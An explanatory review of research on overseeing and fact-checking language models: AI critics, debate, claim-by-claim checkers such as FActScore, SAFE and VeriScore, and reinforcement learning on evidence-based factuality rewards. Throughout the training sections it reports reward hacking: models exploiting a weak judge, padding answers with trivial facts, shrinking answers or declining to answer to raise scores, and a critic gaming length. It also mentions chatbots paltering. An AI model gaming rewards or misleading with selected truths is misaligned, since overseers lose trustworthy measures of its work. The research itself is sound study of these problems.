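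Experts spent more than 400 hours building the benchmark of 944 claims, or roughly 25 minutes per claim. The checker cost $1.16 per claim. A version that handles ten related claims together cost $0.21 per claim and agreed with 76.3% of the labels. At these prices a developer can afford to check reports automatically on a large scale, but needs expensive experts to determine how reliable those checks are.

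### AI critics

An AI critic is a model that reads another model's answer and, unlike DeepMind's checker, lists specific criticisms that a rater can then test. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a critic at OpenAI, called CriticGPT, to review computer code.

To get code with known errors, OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. The contractors recorded each bug and then ranked critiques of the altered code, and CriticGPT was trained on those rankings through RLHF. The human reviewers it was compared with came from the group that rated answers for ChatGPT. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review.

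CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than people did. On errors that ChatGPT had made on its own, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. People who edited CriticGPT's critiques produced more comprehensive reviews than people working alone. These joint reviews were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own, but they contained fewer invented bugs because people deleted some of the false complaints.

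Critics face the same trade-off as the imaginary checker. A critique that lists more problems is more likely to include the real one, but also more likely to include something false. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance, but they did not know which balance would produce the best training data.

They also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had marked "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, they asked people to review the answer again with its critique. In 24% of those cases, the reviewers found that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When second raters re-examined "flawless" answers without critiques, they marked down only 6%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, but they show that ordinary RLHF data contained many errors that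 a critic could help people find.

### Debate

In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers, and the rater, who may know less than either system, decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018 on the premise that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. Researchers usually compare it with a single AI adviser that argues for one answer, right or wrong. That arrangement resembles ordinary RLHF, in which nobody is assigned to point out an answer's errors.

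*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) compared debates between AI advisers with sessions with a single AI adviser, using claims about COVID-19. The advisers could cite reference sources. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a session with a single adviser, who was right only half the time. Single advisers did the most harm when they argued for the wrong answer to judges who had started out right. Only 49% of those judges' final answers were correct. Each session took about 11 minutes, which is a long time to spend on one claim.

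*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. They tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, and arranged for about half to begin with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after consulting a single adviser. The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve, and 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Combining several people's verdicts, weighted by their confidence, gave 65.3% accuracy.

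Debate was less reliable when the judge was another AI model. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but cut that of Gemma 3, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. So a developer can't assume that a small model can replace the human judge.

DeepMind's fact-checking study included a brief form of debate, in which raters saw two versions of the checker's output, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. These raters scored 64.9% on the doubtful sentences, no better than the 67.3% of unaided raters. They did not over-rely on the checker, but they also did not benefit when it was right. Jain and colleagues suggest that the display was too long and that the model had not been trained to argue both sides. Si and colleagues got a similar result when ChatGPT explained both why a claim was true and why it was false. People relied less on wrong explanations,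 but they were no more accurate than people who only read the Wikipedia passages.

Access to facts may help explain the difference. Jain and colleagues note that earlier experiments found debate useful mainly when the debaters knew something the judge did not, such as the contents of a text the judge could not read. DeepMind's raters could search the web themselves, and Si and colleagues' comparison group had the passages.

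It is still unclear whether debate helps judges once models train to win it. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, a 2024 study, judges became more accurate as researchers selected more persuasive debaters, but less accurate as they selected more persuasive single advisers. The result for debate is encouraging because Wen and colleagues found that training models for approval made them better at defending wrong answers.

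In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model to solve mathematics problems. A second copy of the model criticised the solutions, and a weaker model judged whether the final answer was right. Without the critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% for a model rewarded for matching the correct answers. The critic's main benefit was keeping accuracy near its peak as training continued, which matters when a developer has no correct answers to help decide when to stop.

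The critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for length. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues stopped this by limiting critiques to 150 words, which also left less room for careful explanation. The experiment used mathematics and an AI judge, so it does not show that human raters would resist a critic trained to persuade them about facts. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites research on four oversight games. Debate worked best for a given gap in ability between overseer and system, but every method succeeded less often as the system grew stronger.

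## FActScore and SAFE: software that checks answers claim by claim

Google DeepMind's AI checker, which matched the gold label on 87.7% of sentences, first split each sentence into separate claims. Most fact-checking software for long answers now does the same. Two systems developed this approach, FActScore in 2023 and SAFE in 2024. They cut the price of a check by a factor of about 20, and their average scores can come close to human ones, but their labels on individual claims are less reliable.

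### The procedure

A checker of this kind takes five steps:

1. Split the answer into atomic claims, each carrying one piece of information.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "she" with a name.
3. Retrieve evidence for each claim from an encyclopedia or a search engine.
4. Have a language model compare each claim with the evidence and label it supported or not supported.
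5. Divide the number of supported claims by the total.

Suppose a model writes: "Mary I was Queen of England and Ireland from July 1553. She was the daughter of Henry VIII and Anne Boleyn. Her half-brother, Edward VI, succeeded their father in 1547." The checker might produce these eight claims:

| Atomic claim | Label |
|---|---|
| Mary I was Queen of England. | Supported |
| Mary I was Queen of Ireland. | Supported |
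| Mary I became queen in July 1553. | Supported |
| Mary I was a daughter of Henry VIII. | Supported |
| Mary I was a daughter of Anne Boleyn. | Not supported |
| Edward VI was Mary I's half-brother. | Supported |
| Edward VI succeeded Henry VIII. | Supported |
| Edward VI became king in 1547. | Supported |

Mary's mother was Catherine of Aragon, so the score is 7/8, or 87.5%. A rater who had to give one verdict on the second sentence would mark it false, and the correct half would get no credit. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found that 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies mixed supported and unsupported information.

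### FActScore

Min and colleagues first had the claims checked by hand. They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people and paid freelancers to compare every claim with Wikipedia. The freelancers found support for 42.5% of InstructGPT's claims, 58.3% of ChatGPT's and 71.5% of those from Perplexity, which had a search engine. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. The biographies averaged 26 to 41 claims, depending on the system, and each cost about $4 to check.

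The researchers then automated the checking. Their program retrieved Wikipedia passages and prompted a language model to judge whether the claim was true or false, given those passages. For each of the three systems, at least one version of the program came within two percentage points of the human score, but no version was best for all three.

Those two points measure the error in an average, where wrongly approved and wrongly rejected claims cancel out. ChatGPT judged single claims better than a smaller checker built on Llama, but most of its mistakes were false approvals, so its totals came out too high. The smaller checker made more mistakes, but they were split more evenly between false approvals and false rejections. A developer ranking models might reasonably choose the smaller checker, but a user who wants to know which sentence is false needs the more accurate one.

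The score depends on three assumptions: that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they roughly meet these conditions, but many other kinds of answer do not.

### SAFE

Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind extended the method to other subjects in 2024 with SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator. It checks claims against Google Search results instead of Wikipedia, and drops claims it classifies as irrelevant to the question.

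VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking* reported that the researchers compared SAFE with human raters on roughly 16,000 facts. SAFE and the raters gave the same label 72% of the time, according to The Decoder. The researchers then judged a random sample of 100 disagreements themselves, using Google Search. They sided with SAFE in 76% of cases and with the raters in 19%, and found both wrong in 5%.

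If SAFE and the raters were right whenever they agreed, these figures would make SAFE about 93% accurate and the raters about 77%. Both are upper limits, because the two could also agree on a wrong label. The comparison also favoured SAFE because of where each side looked for evidence. The human labels came from FActScore, whose freelancers checked biographies against Wikipedia, while SAFE and the researchers who settled the disagreements searched the wider web. A freelancer could correctly report that Wikipedia did not support a claim and still be marked wrong because another website did. SAFE's higher accuracy therefore partly reflects a better source of evidence, which human raters could also have used.

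Wei and colleagues also changed the score. The supported share rewards a model for writing very little, so they combined it with a measure of how much true information the answer contains. If $S$ of an answer's $T$ claims are supported, and $K$ is the number of supported claims that a full answer should contain, the score is

$$F_1@K = \frac{2PR}{P+R}, \qquad P = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad R = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\, 1\right).$$

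With $K = 20$, the biography of Mary I has $P = 0.875$ and $R = 0.35$, so its score is 0.5. Adding 13 more true claims would raise the score to 0.98, even if they were all trivial.

### VeriScore and FaStFact

FActScore and SAFE treat everything in an answer as a claim to check. Song, Kim and Iyyer found in *VERISCORE* (2024) that SAFE extracted "My grandpa assembled a TV" and "3.2 is a number", neither of which needs checking. SAFE also split one sentence about a museum into four overlapping claims, beginning with "Longwood House is a place", so the sentence could count four times.

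VeriScore extracts only claims that describe a specific event or state in the real world, and it ignores advice, opinions and fiction. It reads the neighbouring sentences while extracting claims, so it can replace pronouns without a separate rewriting step. In 93% of comparisons, human judges preferred its lists of claims to SAFE's.

Verifying the extracted claims was also a problem. When Song and colleagues had people compare 320 claims with search results, the results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 3% and left 42% undecided. VeriScore labels both the contradicted and the undecided claims "unsupported", so most claims with that label are ones the search didn't settle, and many may be true.

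Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *FaStfact*, examined one answer in detail and judged 39 of SAFE's 57 claims faulty because they were vague, repetitive or empty. They blamed the practice of extracting claims one sentence at a time. Their checker, FaStFact, makes three changes:

- It extracts claims from long passages, or from the whole answer at once, which reduces repetition and the number of calls to the language model.
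- It first asks the model to label each claim from memory, and searches only when the model's confidence falls below a threshold.
- It reads whole web pages, which averaged about 7,050 words, instead of the search engine's snippets of about 24 words.

The second change leaves some claims without an outside check, so it is safe only where human labels have shown the model's confidence to be reliable.

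On 400 human-labelled answers, the correct average score was 0.792. With the same language model running all three systems, FaStFact gave 0.780, VeriScore 0.899 and SAFE 0.960. FaStFact's average was close partly because its errors again cancelled out. It scored biographies too high (0.677 instead of 0.522) and open-ended essays and advice too low (0.774 instead of 0.889). Papers presenting newer methods, such as *ElementCheck* (2026), still use these older systems for comparison.

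### What a million checks cost

At the 2023 price of $4 per answer, having people check one million training answers would cost $4 million. Other published figures give very different totals:

| Method | Cost per answer | Cost per million answers |
|---|---|---|
| One freelancer per biography, using Wikipedia (2023) | $4 | $4 million |
| Three professionals per claim, using selected websites (2026) | about $85 | about $85 million |
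| SAFE (2024) | about $0.20 | about $200,000 |
| VeriScore, running on commercial models (2024) | about $2.60 | about $2.6 million |

The $85 figure comes from Niwa and colleagues, whose human checks cost about $7.50 per claim for answers averaging 11.3 claims. The freelancers in 2023 cost only 10 to 15 cents per claim, but their job was easier. One person could usually settle a claim from Wikipedia, while each Japanese claim needed three professionals to inspect about nine candidate pages. The $4 million estimate is therefore low for questions about medicine, law or current events.

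Checking answers with software has become cheaper since 2024. Song and colleagues replaced the commercial models in VeriScore with smaller ones that a developer can run without paying for each call. FaStFact processes about 5,600 tokens per answer, compared with 22,800 for VeriScore and 49,600 for SAFE. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, checking a million answers would cost about $5,600 with FaStFact and $49,600 with SAFE, plus search fees.

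More careful checking still costs more. The checker that Huang and colleagues built for research reports cost $0.21 to $1.16 per claim, or about $2 to $13 for an answer with 11 claims. A freelancer in 2023 cost about the same or less.

Speed also matters, because training cannot continue until the scores arrive. Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) report in *VeriFastScore* that earlier checkers can take more than 100 seconds per answer. At that rate, checking a million answers one at a time would take over three years, though a developer can run many checks at once. To speed up checking, the researchers trained a small model to extract and label all of an answer's claims in a single pass, once a search has supplied the evidence.

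### How the labels go wrong

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) audited VeriScore by having two team members label 300 claims without seeing its verdicts. Among the claims on which the two agreed, 97% of VeriScore's acceptances were correct, but only 65% of its rejections were.

An untrained Llama model scored 35% on biographies, but the correct figure would be about 57% if the audit's error rates applied to them. Wan and colleagues had found the opposite bias, with VeriScore's overall scores too high, so a developer cannot fix the scores by adding a fixed correction.

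The two auditors decided that 24 of the 300 items were not claims. Extraction also varies between runs. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same set of answers, it produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers.

**Missing or wrong evidence.** VeriScore rejected a claim that Japanese people saw stuffed tigers before the Meiji era because no search snippet mentioned both the tigers and the period. A broader search can help. *SAGE* (Badshah et al., 2026) describes a checker that refines its queries based on the first results. The paper reports substantial to perfect agreement with human evaluations on several sets of questions. But a source can be wrong. Min and colleagues found a Wikipedia article whose table listed one award for a film director while its text listed several.

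The choice of source can affect scores more than the choice of model. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of the web, scores fell by about 20 points and the ranking of the models changed. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect with summaries of scientific papers for general readers. Summaries by people scored below the average for AI models when the checker could use only the original paper, but not when it could use outside sources, because the human writers had added accurate background that was not in the paper.

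Liu and colleagues also compared FActScore, SAFE, VeriScore and FaStFact on summaries written by people and by five leading models. All four checkers scored the human summaries higher on average, but the smaller differences between models varied by checker, and no model came first on all four. A developer choosing between two similar models could therefore get a different answer by using a different checker.

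**True claims that mislead together.** One answer stated that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. A checker that splits this sentence can confirm the victory and the reputation without testing whether the victory strengthened the reputation. VeriScore keeps such sentences whole, but it tends to reject them because search results seldom mention the connection. A checker would also approve paltering, the use of selected truths to mislead, which Liang and colleagues found in their shopping chatbots.

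An answer can omit essential facts and still score well. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I that got a high score because its claims were accurate. It described her removal from the line of succession but never explained how she returned to it and became queen. $F_1@K$ does not solve this problem, because it counts true claims regardless of whether they include the essential ones.

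Errors also vary in importance. When asked whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free, one model replied that it normally costs money, which is false. If nine correct details had followed, the answer would still have scored 90%. Niwa and colleagues found that only a quarter of claims answered the question directly. All six models they tested as checkers were 4 to 12 percentage points less accurate on those claims than on supporting details.

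The correct answers to 46% of the questions could change over time. For example, a headset may gain or lose an app. A label is therefore valid only for a stated date. Giving the checkers this date significantly changed the scores of three of the six models and had no clear effect on the other three.

**Shared errors.** A checker that relies on its own memory may share the errors of the model that wrote the answer. Without retrieved text, ChatGPT approved 90% of the claims in biographies it had written, while people found support for 58%. With Wikipedia passages, it approved 65%. Seeing the full answer can also sway a checker. One Japanese model that Niwa and colleagues tested labelled 54% of claims as supported when given each claim with the passage needed to judge it. When they added the question and the full answer, it labelled 93% as supported, although its instructions were to judge only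 the claim.

Such errors do more harm when a developer uses the scores as a training reward, because the model can learn to exploit them.

### The work left to people

People still have to write the rules for checking claims. Niwa and colleagues chose 1,397 web domains that could count as evidence. They excluded two fact-checking sites because a checker could copy the verdicts published there. They also ruled that one annotator's evidence for or against a claim outweighs other annotators' failure to find any, and a different rule would have produced different gold labels from the same research.

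People also have to label test sets for each new kind of claim. *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark of claims from peer reviews, includes 300 that people labelled. The benchmark's automatic labels matched the human ones on 271 of them, but none of the checkers tested scored above 38%.

Software can reduce this work by showing people where to look. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) compared models' verdicts with the gold labels in existing test sets. It used the disagreements to select 344 of 1,749 items for people to re-examine, and found some labels wrong and others open to debate. Like the audits in *DeepFact*, this method misses any mistake that the models and the labels share.

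Even careful people disagree about some claims. The two auditors of VeriScore agreed on only 78% of claims. Niwa and colleagues resolved 98% of their truth labels with fixed rules and had two more annotators discuss the rest, fewer than 40 claims. Settling disputes is therefore a small part of the work for a test set of that size, but at the same rate, a million answers with 11 claims each would leave more than 200,000 claims for people to discuss.

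## Training models on rewards from retrieved evidence

A program that checks an answer for a few cents can also supply the reward in training. Reinforcement learning then works much as in RLHF, except that the score comes from comparing the answer with retrieved documents instead of predicting what a rater would prefer. In the most successful experiments on small open models, such rewards cut the share of unsupported claims by about 40%. They also led models to raise their scores by saying less, adding safe facts or declining to answer, and several papers from 2026 describe attempts to prevent this.

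### From stored comparisons to live checks

Early work kept RLHF's comparisons between answers but had software make them instead of people. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) used software to rank a model's answers by factual accuracy and trained the model on the resulting pairs. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better answer in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely, without a separate reward model. Their model's factual error rate was 53% lower than Llama-2-Chat's on biographies and 50% lower on medical questions. Meta had trained Llama-2-Chat with RLHF, so training on the software's rankings removed errors that training on human preferences had left.

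Developers usually collect the preference pairs for DPO once, before training starts. As the model changes, it can begin to make errors that none of those pairs contain. Online reinforcement learning avoids this by scoring the model's new answers throughout training, but it needs a checker fast enough to do so.

In *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) had the model being trained check its own answers. In their method, RLFH, the model splits its answer into statements, compares each one with Wikipedia passages and labels it on a five-step scale from correct to wrong. It also rates how informative each statement is, because a reward for truth alone would favour refusals and very short answers. The software then applies each reward where the statement appears in the answer, so the penalty for a false date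 falls mainly on that date.

RLFH raised the share of supported claims in Llama 3.1's biographies from 49% to 56%. But the model also refused more often, despite the informativeness score. It attempted 79% of the biographies, down from 84%, and a Qwen model attempted 59%, down from 73%.

Most later experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model writes several answers and the checker scores them. Suppose four answers score 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6, which average 0.7. Training makes the 0.9 answer more likely and the two 0.6 answers less likely, and leaves the 0.7 answer about as likely as before. If all four get the same score, the model learns nothing from that question.

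### Meta's reward for support, detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, applied online training to long answers on many subjects. Meta released the first version in August 2025. The work addresses a weakness in the factual accuracy of reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. On six sets of questions, search results supported 45% of the claims made by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, compared with 55% for the related DeepSeek-V3. The researchers suspect this is because reinforcement learning on mathematics and code neglected factual accuracy.

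Their reward for an answer with $T$ claims, of which $F$ are supported, is

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu W,$$

where $W$ is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set the importance of detail and relevance. An answer in the wrong format earns −1.

The first term is the share of claims that are supported, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid division by zero. On its own, this term favours very short answers. The added 1 offsets this slightly, since an answer with one supported claim out of one scores 0.5, while an answer with fifty out of fifty scores 0.98.

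The detail term increases the reward with each additional supported claim, but by less each time. With $\lambda = 0.01$, going from 7 supported claims to 40 adds less than 0.02 to the reward.

Neither term requires the claims to answer the question. In an early run, the researchers asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The relevance term is meant to lower the reward for such answers.

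The relevance bonus does not always discourage padding. The earlier example biography of Mary I, with 7 of 8 claims supported, would score 0.78, or 0.88 with a relevance bonus of 0.1. Adding 12 true but irrelevant claims would raise the score before the bonus to 0.90, so the padded answer would score higher even if it lost the bonus.

The researchers started with a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters. They had Llama 4 write 7,000 questions, used 3,000 to teach the model a reasoning format by imitation, and used the rest for reinforcement learning. VeriScore, the claim-by-claim checker, originally took about two minutes per answer. The researchers reduced this to less than five seconds by running its steps in parallel. The checker still used 32 graphics processors, while the rest of the training system used 40.

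They tested several versions of the reward:

| Reward | Supported share | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Preferred to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Support only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Support and detail ($\lambda=0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Support and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
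| All three ($\lambda=0.01$) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three ($\lambda=0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding support and detail produced the best factual scores but the least preferred answers, because the model added general facts that had little to do with the question. The researchers chose the version rewarded for support and relevance as their main model. The paper presents a three-part reward, but its main results come from a run in which the detail term had zero weight.

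Training on stored pairs with DPO gave a supported share of 67.8%, almost the same as online training, but a judge preferred the DPO model's answers to the original model's only 37.8% of the time. Online training's main advantage over DPO in this experiment was therefore that its answers were more useful.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody checked these results by hand and cite the cost as the reason. At the $4 per answer they quote, checking 100 answers from each of two models would cost $800, though professional checks of such long answers would cost far more.

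The final test and the training reward used different language models, which reduces the risk that the model had merely learned one checker's quirks. But both followed VeriScore's procedure, so they may share its biases. Amatya and colleagues found that VeriScore wrongly rejects many true claims, so training on its labels may discourage the model from making some true claims that are hard to confirm by searching.

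### An all-or-nothing reward

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, used a simpler reward. A language model checks the whole answer against passages retrieved from the web. The reward is 1 if the passages contradict nothing in the answer and 0 otherwise. Because the checker does not split the answer into claims, it was two to four times faster than the VeriScore reward in their experiments.

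The binary reward gives no partial credit, so a model can't raise it by padding an answer with safe facts. Adding twelve such facts to a biography with one error would raise the share of supported claims, but the binary reward would stay at 0. If the biography had no errors, the reward would stay at 1. When none of the retrieved passages is relevant, every answer should earn 1, so the model learns nothing from that question under GRPO. A reward for supported claims would instead count the failed search against the claims.

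The drawback is that a fabricated claim earns full reward if no retrieved passage contradicts it. A made-up detail about an obscure person could pass because nobody has published a correction.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, using the same algorithm with several different rewards. They measured factual accuracy with a separate checker that required support for each claim, so the test was stricter than the training reward. The last column is a standard length-adjusted measure of how often a judge prefers the model's answers to a reference model's.

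| Reward | Unsupported claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | Preference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7% |
| Overall quality, rated by a language model | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0% |
| VeriScore's supported share | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2% |
| Binary check for contradictions | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9% |

Like RLHF's usual reward, the quality rating scores the answer as a whole. Training on it made long answers slightly less accurate. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the rating by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale. Training on either of the two document-based rewards removed many unsupported claims. This is fairly direct evidence that the source of the reward matters, though a language model's rating is only a stand-in for human preferences.

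In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so the claims dropped were mostly false.

On short questions, the model learned to say "I don't know", which earns the same reward as a correct answer. Out of 100 questions from PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, the original model answered about 20 correctly and 71 incorrectly. The trained model answered 18 correctly and 27 incorrectly, and declined to answer the other 55. When the researchers required an answer to every question, its accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training, so it had not lost knowledge.

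The penalty for moving away from the old model helps explain why the refusals were selective. In the RLHF objective, two answers with equal rewards keep the same odds relative to each other as before training. Suppose the old model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, answers wrongly 35% of the time and says "I don't know" 5% of the time. If training removes only the wrong answers, 92% of the replies will be correct and 8% will be "I don't know". If on another question the old model was right 2% of the time, wrong 90% and uncertain 8%, removing the wrong answers leaves 20% correct and 80% "I don't know".

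Real training only approximates this result. In one set of runs, the researchers made the penalty too weak, and the model earned its reward by writing very short, uninformative answers. Tripling the penalty prevented this. The researchers also stopped training if any general benchmark fell by more than 10%, which partly explains the stable scores in the table.

Luo, Peng and colleagues later found smaller benefits in *Only Say What You Know* (2026), where they trained several models with both the VeriScore reward and the binary reward. The binary reward raised Llama 3.1's score from 61.5 to 68.1, but it raised Qwen3-8B's only from 65.6 to 65.8 and lowered Qwen3-4B's by almost a point. The VeriScore reward showed a similar pattern. Their score combines the share of claims that are supported with the number of supported claims, so a model that removes false claims without adding true ones gains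 less on it. This difference in scoring may explain part of the disagreement with the original experiments, whose large gains do not carry over to every measure.

### Shorter answers, safer facts and refusals

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, measured what a strict reward leaves out. They gave an answer a reward of 1 if every factual sentence had support and 0 otherwise. This is stricter than checking for contradictions, because a true sentence with no available evidence also reduces the reward to 0.

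Under this reward, the share of fully supported answers from Qwen3-4B rose from 21% to 41%, but the model's coverage of the information a good answer should contain fell from 46% to 33%. For an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, full support rose from 21% to 51%, coverage fell from 36% to 16%, and the average number of factual sentences per answer fell from 19.4 to 8.6.

Shorter answers are more likely to be free of errors. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of being right, a ten-claim answer is free of errors about 60% of the time and a thirty-claim answer about 21% of the time. In early runs, the DeepSeek model's answers shrank sharply within a few training steps. The researchers then gave a fixed penalty to answers too short to judge, which prevents the most extreme cases but not the general tendency towards shorter answers.

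A model can also keep its answers long but make them less informative. Chen, Asai and colleagues found that when they rewarded a model for the share of its claims that VeriScore counted as supported, it replaced specific information with broad, trivially true statements. Its answers still got worse when they converted that share into a yes-or-no reward with a threshold of 50%. When they rewarded the share of claims that no document contradicted, the model added correct statements of little relevance. When they used a factuality rating from 0 to 10, it adopted styles that the checker scored higher. These results suggest that the binary reward is harder to exploit because it judges the whole answer strictly, not merely because it has two possible values.

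Training with the strict reward can also hurt performance on tasks where factual support is not the main concern. After this training, the share of creative-writing comparisons that Qwen3-4B won against a fixed opponent fell from 21% to 11%.

Standard reinforcement fine-tuning can make models answer when they should decline. Developers commonly reward a correct final answer, for example to a mathematics problem. If a refusal scores no higher than a wrong answer, guessing can only raise the model's score. Song, Shi and Zhao call the result a hallucination tax. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025), they tested models on mathematics problems that had no answer because a condition was missing, ambiguous or unrealistic, or because the question itself was missing. Standard reinforcement fine-tuning could reduce refusals on these problems by more than 80%.

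Making 10% of the training problems unanswerable restored much of the models' tendency to refuse when appropriate, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems. The benefit extended to factual questions. The method needs no search engine during training, because whoever removes a necessary condition already knows that the problem has no answer.

### Repairs proposed in 2026

**Checklists of required content.** Wang and colleagues added a reward for covering the points an answer should include. For each question, two language models each drafted a checklist, called a rubric, of required and optional points, and another model merged the drafts. Required points earn up to 0.8, and optional points add up to 0.2 only if the answer covers every required point. An answer that covers 8 of 10 required points scores 0.64 for coverage.

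The combined reward gives 50% of its weight to full support, 40% to coverage and 10% to relevance. An answer with one unsupported sentence can still earn credit for its coverage.

| Model and reward | Fully supported answers | Coverage of the checklist | Creative-writing wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 21% | 46% | 21% |
| Support only | 41% | 33% | 11% |
| Checklist only | 10% | 55% | 38% |
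| Combined | 27% | 50% | 29% |
| DeepSeek 8B, before training | 21% | 36% | 5% |
| Support only | 51% | 16% | 2% |
| Checklist only | 15% | 53% | 6% |
| Combined | 38% | 46% | 6% |

Rewarding models only for the checklist made them cover more but also invent more. Training with the combined reward improved on the original model on every measure, but lost much of the gain in support. Nearly three-quarters of Qwen3-4B's answers still contained at least one unsupported sentence.

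The checklists also do not guarantee that answers are checked against outside evidence. Half of the 4,000 training questions had no accompanying document, so the checker could rely on its own knowledge when judging answers to them. It would then not penalize a mistake that it shared with the model in training.

**Reliability labels within the reasoning.** Luo and colleagues proposed letting a model consider doubtful ideas in its reasoning as long as it keeps them out of the final answer. They used VeriScore to check each reasoning step against search results and labelled the step reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrote the answer to remove or soften anything that came from unreliable steps. The model learned by imitation to produce the labelled reasoning and the rewritten answer together.

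In a sample of 1,000 answers, the rewriting raised the average share of supported claims from 68% to 80%. After training, Llama 3.1 scored 71.8 on the combined measure, compared with 68.1 for the binary reward. Qwen3-8B scored 69.1, and 70.6 after also learning from a stronger model. Training by imitation gives the model no score to exploit during training, but the model can learn mistakes from VeriScore's labels. VeriScore also produced the final scores, so the evaluation would miss some of those mistakes.

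**Hiding the answer from the checker.** Language models are more likely to approve a claim when it appears in a fluent answer. Niwa and colleagues tested one checker that approved 54% of claims when given only the relevant passage and 93% when also given the question and the full answer. *MARCH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removed this influence by hiding the answer from the checker.

Their system uses one language model in three roles:

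1. The Solver answers a question from a set of documents.
2. The Proposer turns each important number in the answer into a question. If the answer states that 50 people will take the bar exam in Beijing in 2025, it asks how many people will take that exam there in 2025.
3. The Checker answers these questions from the documents, without seeing the Solver's answer.

The reward is 0 if every number matches and −1 if any number differs. Training on medical questions raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score from 57% to 85% on FACTS Grounding, which tests whether answers stick to a supplied document. The researchers reported the version of the model with the best average across their test benchmarks, so the gain would probably be somewhat smaller on new data.

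They also compared the all-or-nothing reward with a penalty proportional to the share of wrong numbers. The all-or-nothing reward did better, averaging 61.3% across seven tests, compared with 55.5% for the proportional penalty. In this setting, the documents contain the information the model needs, so a strict reward discourages full answers less than it does when the model has to rely on memory.

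As training continued, however, the Proposer wrote fewer questions, which gave the Checker fewer chances to find an error. An instruction to write at least three questions largely stopped the decline, but the Proposer may still not choose the numbers most likely to be wrong. The system also does not check names, causes or other claims without numbers, so an answer could give the right date for the wrong person and earn full reward.

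**Counts instead of a model checker.** In *Beyond Math and Code*, Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026) tried to make checks efficient enough to run on every sentence. They calculate that a short training run of 100 updates, with 48 answers per update and five sentences per answer, needs 24,000 checks. Their method, CorVer, uses a small program to pick out the subject and object of each sentence, then counts how often the two appear near each other in Wikipedia. A sentence loses 0.2 points if there are no matches and 0.1 if there are one to four. Its score doesn't change with five to 19 matches, and it gains 0.1 with 20 or more.

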